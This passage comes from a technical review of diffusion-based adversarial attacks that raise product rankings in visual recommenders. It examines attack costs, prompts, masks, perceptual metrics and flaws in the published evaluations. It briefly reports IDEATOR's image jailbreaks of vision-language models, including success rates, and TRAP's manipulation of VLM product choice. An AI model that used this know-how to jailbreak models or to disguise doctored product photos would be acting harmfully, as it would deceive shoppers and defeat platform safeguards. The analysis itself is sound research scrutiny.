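Passing gradients back through the sampler, as AUV-Fusion does, takes a lot of memory. Ordinary back-propagation keeps the intermediate results of every denoising step until the gradient is complete, so fifty steps need roughly fifty times the memory of one. The attacker can instead divide the steps into segments, store only the code at the start of each segment, and recompute the rest when the gradient reaches that segment. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that attacks on purification defences limit memory this way. Recomputing adds about one extra pass through the network per step.

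Starting the attack late in the denoising also reduces computation. HAM divides the noise schedule into 30 steps but attacks only the last 12. At each attacked step it simulates all the remaining steps, so it needs 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 simulated steps per image. Attacking all 30 would need 465. HAM takes 21.6 seconds per image, compared with 29.9 for DiffAttack and more than 200 for ACA.

*ObjectAdv*, by Zhao, Liang and colleagues, goes further and attacks only the last 5 of 50 steps, which takes about 15 seconds. A version that attacks only the final step takes 4.5 seconds and still fools ResNet-50 every time when it has that network's gradients, but its images differ slightly more from the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.89 instead of 0.91. Early steps set the object's layout and shape and late steps fill in detail, so attacking late helps preserve a product's outline. A late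 attack might work on a ranker that responds to texture but fail on one that responds to the cut of a jacket. Neither has been tested in the recommender studies.

Guidance avoids the long chain of derivatives. In Dhariwal and Nichol's method, each step needs only the gradient of the attacked network at the current picture. AdvDiffVLM, the attack in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024), steers the denoising this way, with gradients combined from several models. It generates images 5 to 10 times faster than three other attacks. Combining several models could suit a seller who doesn't know which extractor the platform uses.

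The same paper explains that AdvDiffuser, one of those rivals, is weaker on hard tasks because it relies on high-frequency noise, much of which the denoising removes. This is relevant to IPDGI because its signal also starts as pixel noise optimised without regard to the denoiser.

An attacker without gradients can generate many versions of an image and keep the best. In IDEATOR, one VLM proposes images that might make another VLM break its rules, and a diffusion model draws them. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that this succeeded 94% of the time against MiniGPT-4, a small open model, after an average of 5.3 queries. Against the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the success rates were 46% and 20%.

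Such a search is practical only with few settings to vary. One useful setting is edit strength, the share of the noise schedule that a photo goes through before denoising begins. TRAP, an attack on VLMs that choose between products, searches over edit strength and guidance scale. Trying five values of each would produce 25 pictures, while AUV-Fusion's perturbation has 3,136 numbers to set. On a recommender, the seller would have to upload every version and wait for the new rank, as in the attack of Cohen and colleagues.

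### Prompts and classifier-free guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance needs a separate classifier trained on noisy images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* does without one. It trains a single network to predict the noise both with a condition, such as a class label or a prompt, and without one, in which case an empty token takes the condition's place. At each step the generator makes both predictions and combines them:

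$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, C) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt and $w$ the guidance scale. At $w = 0$ the prompt has no influence, and at $w = 1$ the generator uses the prediction made with the prompt. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that above 1, the result also moves away from the prediction made without the prompt. Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one value without a prompt and 0.54 with the prompt "brown leather boot". At $w = 7.5$, a common setting, the generator multiplies the difference of 0.04 by 7.5 and uses 0.50 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.80.

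IPDGI's guidance scale is a different quantity from $w$, despite having the same name. Raising IPDGI's scale is supposed to pull the picture towards the original photo, while raising $w$ pulls it towards the text.

With an empty prompt, the two predictions are the same, so the bracket is zero and $w$ has no effect. The noisy code of the photo is then the only source of information about the product. An empty prompt, as in AUV-Fusion, therefore tends to keep the original content, because no text pulls the picture towards a different shoe. Detail that the noise has covered is still lost, and the model replaces it using what it learned about images in general.

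A prompt describes a category better than it describes a particular item. At a high $w$, "brown leather boot" pulls the picture towards a typical brown boot, which may have different stitching or lack the scratch that a buyer of second-hand boots wants to see. Even a correct prompt can spoil the reconstruction of an inverted photo, because the inversion runs with an empty prompt and the denoising follows a different path. As Wang and colleagues describe, many attacks correct for this with null-text inversion, which adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt at each step until the path matches the original. HAM drops the prompt and relies on the network's attention to the picture. This change alone lowered its FID from 69.7 to 62.9, but didn't make the attack transfer better.

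ObjectAdv uses prompts as part of the attack. For a photo of a lorikeet, Zhao and colleagues tried the prompt "cockatoo" throughout denoising, and the bird's shape changed. With "lorikeet" throughout, the picture looked good but no longer fooled the classifier. They therefore use the true category in the early steps and switch to a closely related one at the end. Without the switch, success against ResNet-50 fell from 99.2% to 93.8%, but the FID improved from 26.8 to 24.8.

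Strong prompts should also deform products in photos, since the generator deforms an object in the same way whichever network the attacker wants to fool. Switching is less certain to help here. A wrong category name helps to confuse a classifier, but a seller would need words that describe what customers like. A picture that follows those words closely may no longer show the product truthfully.

### Masks and image quality

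A mask limits the change to part of the picture. ObjectAdv applies it to the latent code:

$$z^* \leftarrow M \cdot z^* + (1 - M)\cdot z$$

where $z^*$ is the attacked code, $z$ the clean one, and $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. To find the object, Zhao and colleagues use the diffusion model's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each place in the picture responds to each word of the prompt. Against ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time without a mask and 99.2% with it, while the FID improved from 39.6 to 26.8. The position of the mask mattered. A random one reduced success to 84.6%.

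In that test the mask barely reduced the attack's success, but the AdvDiffVLM paper reports that AdvDiffuser's mask left too little room for change on demanding tasks. The results probably differ because ObjectAdv needed only to cause a wrong label, no matter which, whereas AdvDiffVLM's targeted task requires a particular output. Moving a product's features towards a reference item is closer to the targeted task.

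There is also a reason specific to rankers. A ResNet extractor averages each feature over a grid of 7 × 7 positions, and the background counts as much as the product. If the product fills 40% of the photo, a mask leaves the attack with direct control of only about 20 of the 49 positions. (Each position also takes in some of its surroundings, so the real loss is smaller.)

Zhao and colleagues also checked how much attacks gain from damaging the picture. They kept only images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 22, which means their colour values differ from the original by a root mean square of less than about 20 levels. Across six classifiers, the average success of AdvDiff, which guides the sampler towards a wrong class, fell from 68.5% to 0.5%. ACA fell from 63.9% to 7.7%, and ObjectAdv only from 54.3% to 50.4%. This filter favours attacks that leave the background alone, as ObjectAdv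 does. Even so, a seller can't use a photo if shoppers would notice the damage. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ling and colleagues report exposure separately for photos that pass a quality threshold.

### IPDGI: four settings, one at a time

Chen and colleagues tried five values for each of four settings, keeping the other three at their defaults. They measured exposure with ER@5 and image quality with FID.

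| Setting | Default | Exposure | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit, 16 to 256 | 16 | Highest at 256, but lower at 128 than at 32 or 64 | Worse as the limit grows |
| Optimisation rounds | 30 | Two best results at 20 and 100 | Two best results also at 20 and 100 |
| Diffusion steps | 15 | Peak at 30, with 100 among the two best | Worse with more steps |
| Guidance scale | 15 | Better at higher scales | Follows a similar trend to exposure |

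A larger perturbation reliably made the pictures worse, but it didn't always raise exposure. If the perturbation drives the result, doubling the limit from 64 to 128 shouldn't lower exposure, but thirty rounds may be too few to optimise a larger perturbation well, or the differences may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues recommend about 30 steps. On the noise schedule assumed earlier for IPDGI, going from 15 steps to 30 raises the perturbation that enters the photo from about 1.0 to 1.7 brightness levels, and 100 steps raise it to about 5. The random noise grows in the same proportion, so the model has to redraw more of the picture. A peak at 30 could be where these two effects balance, but a second high value at 100 doesn't fit that explanation well.

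The result for guidance is the hardest to interpret. Chen and colleagues argue that a high guidance scale helps both exposure and image quality. But they also write that exposure and FID follow very similar trends, which would mean that images get worse as exposure rises. The plus sign in their printed formula would cause FID to rise, so the sign may be wrong in the code as well as in the paper.

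The size of the effect is also puzzling. The printed formula uses the gradient of a plain norm, which always has length 1. Over 15 steps at scale 15, this gradient is spread across 196,608 colour values and shifts a typical one by about 0.02 brightness levels in total. Either the code uses a different distance, or guidance had almost no effect and the trend is due to chance.

These results could plausibly be due to chance, because the denoising is random and Chen and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs. They also don't name the dataset or the recommender used in these tests. Their two datasets have 112 and 6 target items, and with six items a single photo can noticeably change the average. Because they varied one setting at a time, we also don't know whether 30 steps would still be best with a larger perturbation.

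The choice of reference item had a clearer effect. When IPDGI imitated the most popular item in the whole catalogue instead of one from the target's own group, exposure fell on all three recommenders, sometimes below that of photos passed through the diffusion model without any perturbation. A poorly chosen reference item can therefore cancel the gains from the other settings.

### AUV-Fusion: how many steps?

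Ling and colleagues varied only the number of diffusion steps in an attack on VBPR, using the Amazon Men dataset. The average HR@20 of the target items was 0.031 at 25 steps, 0.045 at 50 and 0.044 at 100. On average, a target item reached the top 20 of about 470 more users at 50 steps than at 25, and about 26 fewer at 100 than at 50. They conclude that 25 steps are too few to integrate the signal fully and that 50 are enough.

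"Steps" probably means something different in AUV-Fusion than in IPDGI. In IPDGI, the number of steps most likely determines how much noise is added to the photo. AUV-Fusion uses DDIM sampling, where the number of steps normally determines how finely the noise schedule is divided, and a separate setting determines where in the schedule the attack starts. So the peak at 30 steps in one study and the plateau from 50 in the other neither confirm nor contradict each other.

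An ablation makes the low value at 25 steps harder to explain. Without the perturbation, the items still had an HR@20 of 0.023, half that of the full attack, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The full attack at 25 steps scored less than 1.5 of these standard deviations higher. Rebuilding the photo with the diffusion model may therefore change an item's rank even without an adversarial signal, and the number of steps could affect that change. Ling and colleagues don't report a hit rate for the original photos, so it is unclear how much the rebuilding alone contributes.

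The attack did better with 50 steps than with 25 in this study, but testing three values on one dataset and one recommender can't establish the best number of steps in general. DVBPR may respond to different details than VBPR, and Tradesy's photos and customers differ from Amazon's. The best number may also depend on the perturbation's strength and the step at which it is introduced, neither of which the study varied, except by switching the perturbation off.

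## How is "looks unchanged" measured, and can the measures be trusted?

A seller gains little from a higher rank if shoppers can see that the photo is doctored, so studies of these attacks usually also report how closely the altered pictures resemble the originals. To look unchanged, a picture must show no sign of tampering and must still show the same product. An image generator can meet the first requirement but fail the second, by changing a shoe's design without leaving visible traces. Pixel noise can leave such traces, but it doesn't change the design.

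### A shoe with a different sole

A hypothetical photo of a shoe has 224 × 224 pixels and therefore 150,528 colour values. A plain light-grey background fills 60% of the frame, and the shoe's smooth sole takes up 4%. The photo is altered in three ways. The first version has faint noise that moves every value up or down by 8 levels. The second is darker by 20 levels throughout. The third is the only one that shows a different shoe, because a generator has drawn ridges on the sole, changing every value there by 40 levels and none elsewhere.

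The simplest measures use the change $\delta_p$ at each colour value $p$:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_p |\delta_p|, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_p \delta_p^2}$$

The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest single change, and the $L_2$ distance adds up all the changes. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two photos, $x$ and $y$, in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

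Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the photos, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical photos score 1. For the example, we assume brightness within a window varies by about 40 levels on the shoe's textured upper and not at all on the background and the smooth sole.

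| Altered version | Same shoe? | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8 levels everywhere | Yes | 8 | 3,104 | 0.66 |
| Darker by 20 levels | Yes | 20 | 7,760 | 0.99 |
| Ridged sole | No | 40 | 3,104 | 0.96 |

The ridged sole and the faint noise have exactly the same $L_2$ distance from the original, and the darker photo is much farther away. The ridged sole has the largest $L_\infty$ distance, but ridges of 30 levels would be within the limit of 32 that Liu and Larson used. SSIM gives the wrong shoe a much higher similarity score than the right shoe with noise.

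The SSIM result comes from the plain background. Noise of 8 levels lowers the score of a flat window to about 0.48, but the score of a textured window only to 0.98. The ridged sole greatly lowers the scores of the windows it covers, but they are only 4% of the photo.

SSIM also penalises changes that people hardly notice. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) traces SSIM and several similar metrics to image compression, where the task is to detect subtle differences between a file and its compressed copy. In tests reported in *MS-GS* (2025), which presents a method for rendering 3D scenes, shifting an image by a few pixels made SSIM drop steeply. A generator that redraws a shoe two pixels to the left would therefore score badly for a harmless change.

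### Comparing features instead of pixels

Newer measures compare what a neural network computes from the two photos. The most common is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), for which *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) gives the formula

$$d = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{H_\ell W_\ell} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_\ell \odot \left( \hat{\phi}_\ell(x)_{hw} - \hat{\phi}_\ell(y)_{hw} \right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

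At each layer $\ell$ of the network, $\hat{\phi}_\ell(x)_{hw}$ is the normalised feature vector at position $(h,w)$, and $H_\ell$ and $W_\ell$ are the height and width of the grid. The weights $w_\ell$ come from human judgements and determine how much each feature counts. A lower LPIPS value means the photos are more similar. LPIPS averages over positions, so a new sole affects only a small part of the sum. *CLPIPS* (2026) adds that LPIPS puts every difference on a single scale, although one person may care about colour and another about composition.

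CLIP similarity is the cosine between the two photos' CLIP vectors:

$$\frac{f_C(x)^{\top} f_C(y)}{\lVert f_C(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_C(y)\rVert}$$

CLIP learned from image captions, and "grey running shoe" describes the shoe with either sole, so its training does little to teach it to distinguish them. Kuwahara, Kawanami and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Perceptual Reliability of Latent Attribute Control in Diffusion-Based Fashion Generation*, warn that CLIP scores may not match how people judge generated fashion images. Researchers also compute the same cosine similarity with DINO, a network trained on images without captions, which may preserve more of the differences between two shoes that share a description.

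DreamSim combines several pretrained networks and tunes them on human judgements of similarity. In a user study for *UniSlider* (2026), a tool for gradual image editing, people saw an original and two edits and said which edit had changed the image more. The researchers used these answers to compute a strength for every edit in 15 scenes, then compared the strengths with each metric's scores. DreamSim and a newer metric, TPIPS, matched these strengths most closely, followed by LPIPS and then CLIP.

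*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether metrics rate two crops of a real texture as more similar than a real crop and a generated one. DreamSim did so most consistently. Its scores also barely changed under the pixel shifts in the *MS-GS* test.

None of these tests used adversarial product photos. Participants in the *UniSlider* study judged how much an edit changed an image, not whether two photos showed the same shoe. A metric that is rightly insensitive to a two-pixel shift could also fail to detect a new row of stitching.

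### Visible change and rank change

In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, Merra (2021) measured LPIPS for the category attacks that tried to pass sandals off as running shoes. To show whether a stronger effect on the ranking comes with more visible damage, the table sets these values beside the ranking results of Anelli and colleagues for the same catalogue, Amazon Men, with VBPR and an undefended extractor.

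| Attack | LPIPS | Sandals in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.64 |
| C&W | 0.0023 | 0.60 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 0.0069 | 1.57 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 0.0171 | 0.61 |

FGSM produced the most visible change by LPIPS but didn't increase the sandals' presence, while PGD more than doubled it with less than half the LPIPS. Both attacks had the same $L_\infty$ limit, so an equal limit doesn't make photos equally hard to tell from the originals. On Amazon Women, FGSM's LPIPS was again about 2.5 times PGD's.

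LPIPS therefore doesn't show whether an attack works. Merra relied on LPIPS values alone to judge the changes barely perceptible. LPIPS has no agreed threshold at which people start to notice a change, so only a test with people could confirm that judgment. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing perceptual and recommendation mutation of adversarially-poisoned visual recommenders*, compared 24 combinations of attacks, defences and recommenders and also stressed the importance of human evaluation.

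### IPDGI's evidence: two sets of photos

Chen and colleagues support their claim that IPDGI is hard to notice with example pictures and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. On Amazon Beauty, IPDGI's photos had an FID of 14.25, compared with 114.55 for Liu and Larson's pixel attack. On Amazon Baby, the scores were 22.54 and 265.48.

FID passes both sets of images through Inception, an image classifier, which turns each picture into 2,048 features. It then summarises each set by its mean and its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With $\mu$ and $A$ for the originals, and $\nu$ and $B$ for the altered photos,

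$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu - \nu \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(A) + \mathrm{Tr}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\left(A^{1/2} B A^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, the FID between the original and attacked photos is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. Suppose two product photos have feature values 1 and 3, and an attack changes them to 3 and 1. Both sets have mean 2 and the same standard deviation, so the FID is 0, although each photo's value has changed by 2, as much as the two products originally differed.

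FID compares sets of images, so Chen and colleagues are mistaken when they write that an FID of 0 would mean no difference between "the two images". If a seller swapped the photos of a shampoo and a hairbrush, the FID would be 0, but shoppers would see the wrong photo for each product.

The scores are still somewhat informative. Because each altered photo has its own original, FID can't exceed the average squared distance between a photo's features and those of its altered copy. (With six photos, the usual covariance formula raises this limit by at most a fifth.) A large FID therefore proves that the photos' Inception features changed a lot, but FID can be small even when they did. So the pixel attack's 265.48 is stronger evidence against that attack than IPDGI's 22.54 is in favour of IPDGI.

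The pixel attack also had twice IPDGI's perturbation limit, and probably only about one brightness level of IPDGI's perturbation reaches the photo. Any attack that changes the picture so little should get a low FID. To tell whether IPDGI is better hidden or just weaker, one would have to compare the two attacks at the same gain in exposure.

### Why six photos are too few

The altered photos show the target items, 112 on Amazon Beauty and 6 on Amazon Baby. Each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries (2,048 × 2,049 / 2), but the six Amazon Baby photos provide only 12,288 numbers (6 × 2,048) from which to estimate them.

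Two points in a room lie on one line, so they vary only along that line, whatever the rest of the population looks like. Similarly, six points vary in at most five directions. Inception's feature space has 2,048 dimensions, so with six photos the estimated variance is zero in the other 2,043 directions. With 112 photos, it is still zero in 1,937.

*Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) recounts a warning from FID's creators that users need more than 2,048 images. With fewer, the usual calculation can fail altogether. The paper gives a way to compute the score from fewer images, but the result may still be a poor estimate of the FID. *Hierarchical Patch VAE-GAN* (2020), which presents a video generator, used 50 samples with 512 features. It calls the ordinary score inaccurate, averages over random subsets of 50 features instead, and tells readers not to compare the result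 with those in other papers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, worked out how many images are enough to estimate that distance. Assuming normally distributed features and a fully known reference set, they show that the usual method needs a number of samples proportional to the square of the number of features (about 4.2 million for 2,048 features). They prove that even the best possible method has an error proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, for $d$ features and $n$ samples. By that rule, the error with six photos is about 91 times as large as with 50,000, the usual number for testing image generators.

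Small samples usually make the FID too high, and by different amounts for different generators. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) shows two identically built generators whose ranking reverses as the number of samples changes. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives an artificial example in which even the usual 50,000 samples reliably produce the wrong ranking.

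These results concern independent samples, but IPDGI's photos come in pairs. The bias doesn't carry over directly, since six unaltered copies would correctly score 0. The scores can be treated as a description of these particular photos, and because they differ by factors of 8 and 12, they probably rank the two attacks correctly. But they are weak evidence of what IPDGI would do to other products. According to *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), the scores also depend on the copy of Inception and the resizing method, so 14.25 can't be compared with an FID from another paper.

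### AUV-Fusion's evidence: 100 volunteers

Ling and colleagues instead showed 100 volunteers pairs of photos, each with an original and an altered photo, and asked them to pick the original. After five practice trials, each volunteer saw 25 pairs from Amazon and 25 from Tradesy. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, to match how long shoppers typically look at a product. An image's score is the share of its showings in which volunteers picked it, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell the two apart.

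Ling and colleagues plot the scores in a chart but give no numbers in the text. They conclude that people found AUV-Fusion's photos harder to identify than those of the other attacks. Each dataset has only ten target items, so the 25 pairs from each site must include repeated products or photos of items that the attack didn't promote, but Ling and colleagues don't say which.

Suppose people chose the altered photo 40% of the time. If they either spot the alteration or guess, they spotted it in 20% of trials and guessed in the other 80%, choosing the altered photo in half of those guesses. An average can hide larger differences. If half of the altered photos score 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the average is the ideal score of 0.5, even though people respond very differently to the originals and the copies.

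The volunteers knew that one photo in each pair was altered and could compare the two, which makes tampering easier to spot than in a shop. But a shopper about to pay may be more likely to notice it in another way, by zooming in and looking for much longer than five seconds.

The bigger gap is that the test doesn't measure whether the image matches the product. The volunteers had never seen the shoe, so if both soles look real, they can only guess which one belongs to it. The ridged sole would then score 0.5, and so would a clean photo of a different shoe, even though a buyer would notice the difference when the parcel arrived.

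### Judging single images

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose a test without the original next to the copy. People rate how modified an image looks, and the test compares the average ratings of altered and real images. An attack counts as imperceptible if

$$\left| \mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)] \right| \le \Delta$$

where $R$ is a person's rating, $x'$ an altered image, $x$ a real one and $\Delta$ a tolerance, which they set at 0.2 rating points. Comparing with real images matters because people also suspect genuine photos, especially old or badly lit ones.

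One study used 346 participants to test six attacks on image classifiers, three that use diffusion models and three that change colours. All six failed to produce images that looked unchanged. Participants had to pass checks for colour blindness and for understanding the task, since someone who can't see a colour change would make an attack seem harder to notice than it is. The vision-language model GPT-4o consistently flagged images from only four of the six attacks, so it can't replace people in such a test.

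This result shows that using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee an unsuspicious photo. Fazlija and colleagues didn't test IPDGI or AUV-Fusion, however, so it doesn't show whether shoppers would notice those attacks. Their definition also doesn't solve the problem of the sole, because it requires only that people give both images the same class label, and both shoes are running shoes.

### Grading an attack by its own loss

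A measure is less trustworthy when an attack optimises for it. AUV-Fusion's loss contains CLIP and SSIM, so a good CLIP or SSIM score would mainly show that its training worked. Training rewards any change that these two measures don't detect, even if a person would notice it.

In the shoe example, noise on the plain background lowers SSIM far more than the same noise on the textured upper. Training an attack to keep SSIM high therefore favors changes to the product over changes to the background. CLIP is a neural network, so training an attack through it can find image changes that barely affect its output, much as pixel attacks exploit an extractor.

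Ling and colleagues avoid the most obvious form of this mistake by using human judgments and heatmaps, which show the regions a network responds to, instead of CLIP and SSIM scores. However, their heatmap comparison with SPAF shows only one example. DreamSim wouldn't be a fully independent measure of AUV-Fusion either, because CLIP is one of its component networks.

### What a sound test would include

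A basic test compares each altered photo with its original on measures that the attack did not use. For AUV-Fusion, LPIPS and DINO similarity would qualify. The results should include the worst photos as well as the average, because a seller uploads one photo, not a set. They should also include a control, the same photo passed through the generator with no attack signal, to separate damage done by the generator from damage done by the attack.

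A similarity score for the whole photo isn't enough to check the product. Scoring a closer crop helps, because if the sole fills half the crop instead of 4% of the photo, a new tread counts about 12 times as much in any average. A more direct check would be to show people the altered photo beside genuine photos of several similar shoes, including the real one from another angle, and ask which shoe it shows. People who know the product could also compare the details that buyers rely on, such as stitching, logos, material and wear.

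A test of whether shoppers suspect tampering should show people one photo at a time, real or altered, without the original for comparison or any hint about how many are fake. It needs many answers, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Suppose people call 20% of real photos doctored. If the true rate for altered photos is the same, a study would need roughly 1,400 independent answers for each kind of photo to have a 90% chance of showing that the two rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. With only 50 answers for each kind, even a difference between 20% and 35% would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

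## Do generative attacks outperform pixel attacks?

Chen et al. and Ling et al. each compared their generative attacks with Liu and Larson's pixel attacks on the same recommenders, and the generated photos got more exposure in every comparison. It is less clear how much better the generative attacks are. Most of IPDGI's gains are a few per cent, and AUV-Fusion keeps two fifths of its exposure with its adversarial signal switched off. The pixel attacks also did far worse in both studies than in Liu and Larson's original tests.

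### IPDGI: small gains and one large one

Chen and colleagues tested three recommenders on two datasets and counted exposure in the top 5, 10 and 20, which gives 18 comparisons. Their pixel attack works like EXPA. These are the results for the top five (ER@5):

| Dataset | Recommender | Unaltered photo | Pixel attack | IPDGI | IPDGI's gain over unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | VBPR | 0.0095 | 0.0091 | 0.0149 | 57% |
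| Amazon Beauty | DVBPR | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 12% |
| Amazon Beauty | AMR | 0.0183 | 0.0173 | 0.0187 | 2% |
| Amazon Baby | VBPR | 0.0180 | 0.0160 | 0.0187 | 4% |
| Amazon Baby | DVBPR | 0.0170 | 0.0168 | 0.0180 | 6% |
| Amazon Baby | AMR | 0.0157 | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 5% |

Apart from the 57% gain, IPDGI's gains across all 18 comparisons were between 0.6% and 11.8%. The pixel attack's results ranged from an 11% loss to a 1% gain, and it never raised ER@5.

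In its best case, IPDGI put the average target item into the top five for about 131 of the 8,787 users, up from 83. But the number of users with the item in their top ten rose only from 237 to 240, so almost all of the gain came from items moving up a few places within the top ten. The starting value was also so low that, even after the attack, these items had less exposure than the unaltered photos in the other five rows.

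All 18 comparisons show a rise, but they aren't independent, so they are weaker evidence that the attack works than 18 separate tests would be. The top five is part of the top ten, and all three recommenders probably received the same altered photos, because the attack depends only on the extractor they share. The evidence therefore comes from two sets of photos, one of 112 and one of six. For the set of six, the gain under VBPR is about four more users per item.

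IPDGI did little harm to overall recommendation accuracy. NDCG@5 fell by 2.9% to 3.9% on Amazon Beauty and didn't change on Amazon Baby. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the promoted items taking places from others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel attack lowered NDCG@5 by 1.3% to 1.9% without promoting anything into the top five. Some of the altered items may have been the held-out purchases used to test the recommender.

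### AUV-Fusion: a large lead on one recommender

Ling and colleagues compared two attacks that add pixel noise (EXPA and INSA) with two that use a generator (SPAF and AUV-Fusion). The table gives top-five hit rates on Amazon Men and top-20 hit rates on Tradesy.

| | VBPR | DVBPR | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon Men, HR@5** | | | |
| EXPA | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| INSA | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0037 |
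| SPAF | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.0049 |
| AUV-Fusion | 0.0205 | 0.0011 | 0.0095 |
| **Tradesy, HR@20** | | | |
| EXPA | 0.0099 | 0.0061 | 0.0058 |
| INSA | 0.0122 | 0.0066 | 0.0069 |
| SPAF | 0.0137 | 0.0073 | 0.0076 |
| AUV-Fusion | 0.0137 | 0.0076 | 0.0098 |

Under VBPR on Amazon Men, AUV-Fusion put the average target item into the top-five recommendations of about 700 users, compared with 83 for SPAF, 40 for INSA and 7 for EXPA. On Tradesy, SPAF and AUV-Fusion performed equally well under VBPR, and under DVBPR they differed by less than the standard deviation of either.

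In Ling and colleagues' results for Amazon Men, AUV-Fusion's hit rate was 8.5 times SPAF's under VBPR but only about twice SPAF's under DVBPR and AMR. This contradicts their statement that the improvements are especially evident for more complex recommenders such as DVBPR and AMR. Under DVBPR, which trains its own extractor, AUV-Fusion reached only 37 users per item. The large lead under VBPR may therefore depend on the attacker's stand-in network resembling the platform's.

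In another test, Ling and colleagues trained the attacks on one site's data and used them against VBPR on the other site. AUV-Fusion lost little:

| HR@5 under VBPR | EXPA | INSA | SPAF | AUV-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Tradesy, tested on Amazon Men | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.0029 | 0.0188 |
| Trained on Amazon Men, tested on Tradesy | 0.0020 | 0.0028 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |

On Amazon Men, AUV-Fusion had scored 0.0205 with purchase histories from the site itself, so its score was only 8% lower without them. INSA and SPAF did slightly better with data from another site. Ling and colleagues conclude that AUV-Fusion transfers well between sites. But the results could also mean that the histories of the site's own customers contribute little to the attack.

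### Why the pixel attacks did so badly

When Liu and Larson attacked VBPR on Amazon Men, INSA put cold items into the top five recommendations for 27% of users, and EXPA did so for 1.5%. In Ling and colleagues' test, the figures were 0.12% for INSA and 0.02% for EXPA.

Much of this drop is probably because the attacker knows less. INSA relies on an insider's access to the taste vectors and EXPA on access to the extractor, but Ling and colleagues allow neither. They don't explain how INSA gets taste vectors without that access. Presumably it estimates them with a separate model, and those estimates may not match the platform's vectors. INSA is a weak baseline in this setting because it was designed for an attacker with inside knowledge.

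The two studies also ran the attacks for different numbers of rounds. In the original study, EXPA had 5,000 rounds to optimise each photo and INSA had 10, while Ling and colleagues gave both pixel attacks 100.

The pixel attacker in Chen and colleagues' study knows the extractor, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the weak baseline. The choice of reference item may explain part of it. Chen and colleagues describe this choice inconsistently, saying in one place that the pixel attack picks a popular item at random and in another that it always uses the most popular one. Either way, the reference may look nothing like the target, and a popular item doesn't necessarily have features that the ranker scores highly, as Liu and Larson found with their grey coat.

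Chen and colleagues' target items also had some purchase history, unlike Liu and Larson's, and this limits the effect of a new photo under VBPR and AMR. DVBPR does not use that history, but the pixel attack still did not change ER@5 under DVBPR on Amazon Beauty.

This result is hard to explain. If the attack had closely copied the reference item's features, the target would have ranked about as high as the reference for every user. Either the noise did not change the features enough, or the reference item ranked no higher than the unpopular targets, or the attacked items displaced each other in the rankings.

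The last possibility arises because Chen and colleagues appear to have replaced all the target photos at once, as they explicitly did when they measured side effects. Liu and Larson attacked one item at a time. Suppose 112 items all imitate the same reference, and 30% of users like it enough to put it in their top five. Only five of the 112 copies fit into each of those lists, so the average ER@5 is 0.30 × 5/112 = 0.013, which is lower than the 0.0153 of the unaltered photos. An attack that works for one item could therefore look useless when 112 items use it together. The effect would be smaller for IPDGI, because items in different groups imitate different references. This crowding can't explain the results on Amazon Baby, though, where there were only six targets.

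Chen and colleagues ranked all items instead of a shortlist, but their catalogues were so small that this shouldn't have disadvantaged the pixel attack much. Their exposure figures are surprisingly high for a ranking of the whole catalogue. With 20 places per list and 1,480 items on Amazon Beauty, the average item appears in 1.4% of top-20 lists. The unaltered target items appeared in 6.4% to 6.7%, even though Chen and colleagues chose them for being unpopular. Together, these 112 items would have filled more than a third of all places before any attack.

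The accuracy figures are odd as well. For VBPR on Amazon Beauty, NDCG was 0.031 for the top 5, 0.047 for the top 10 and 0.072 for the top 20. Ranking 97 items at random would give 0.030, 0.047 and 0.073. The accuracy figures, like the earlier ones, would make more sense if each item had competed with about 100 others, a procedure Chen and colleagues say they avoided. The published figures don't show whether this happened. If it did, the recommenders would have been hardly better than chance, and a test on them would reveal little about any attack.

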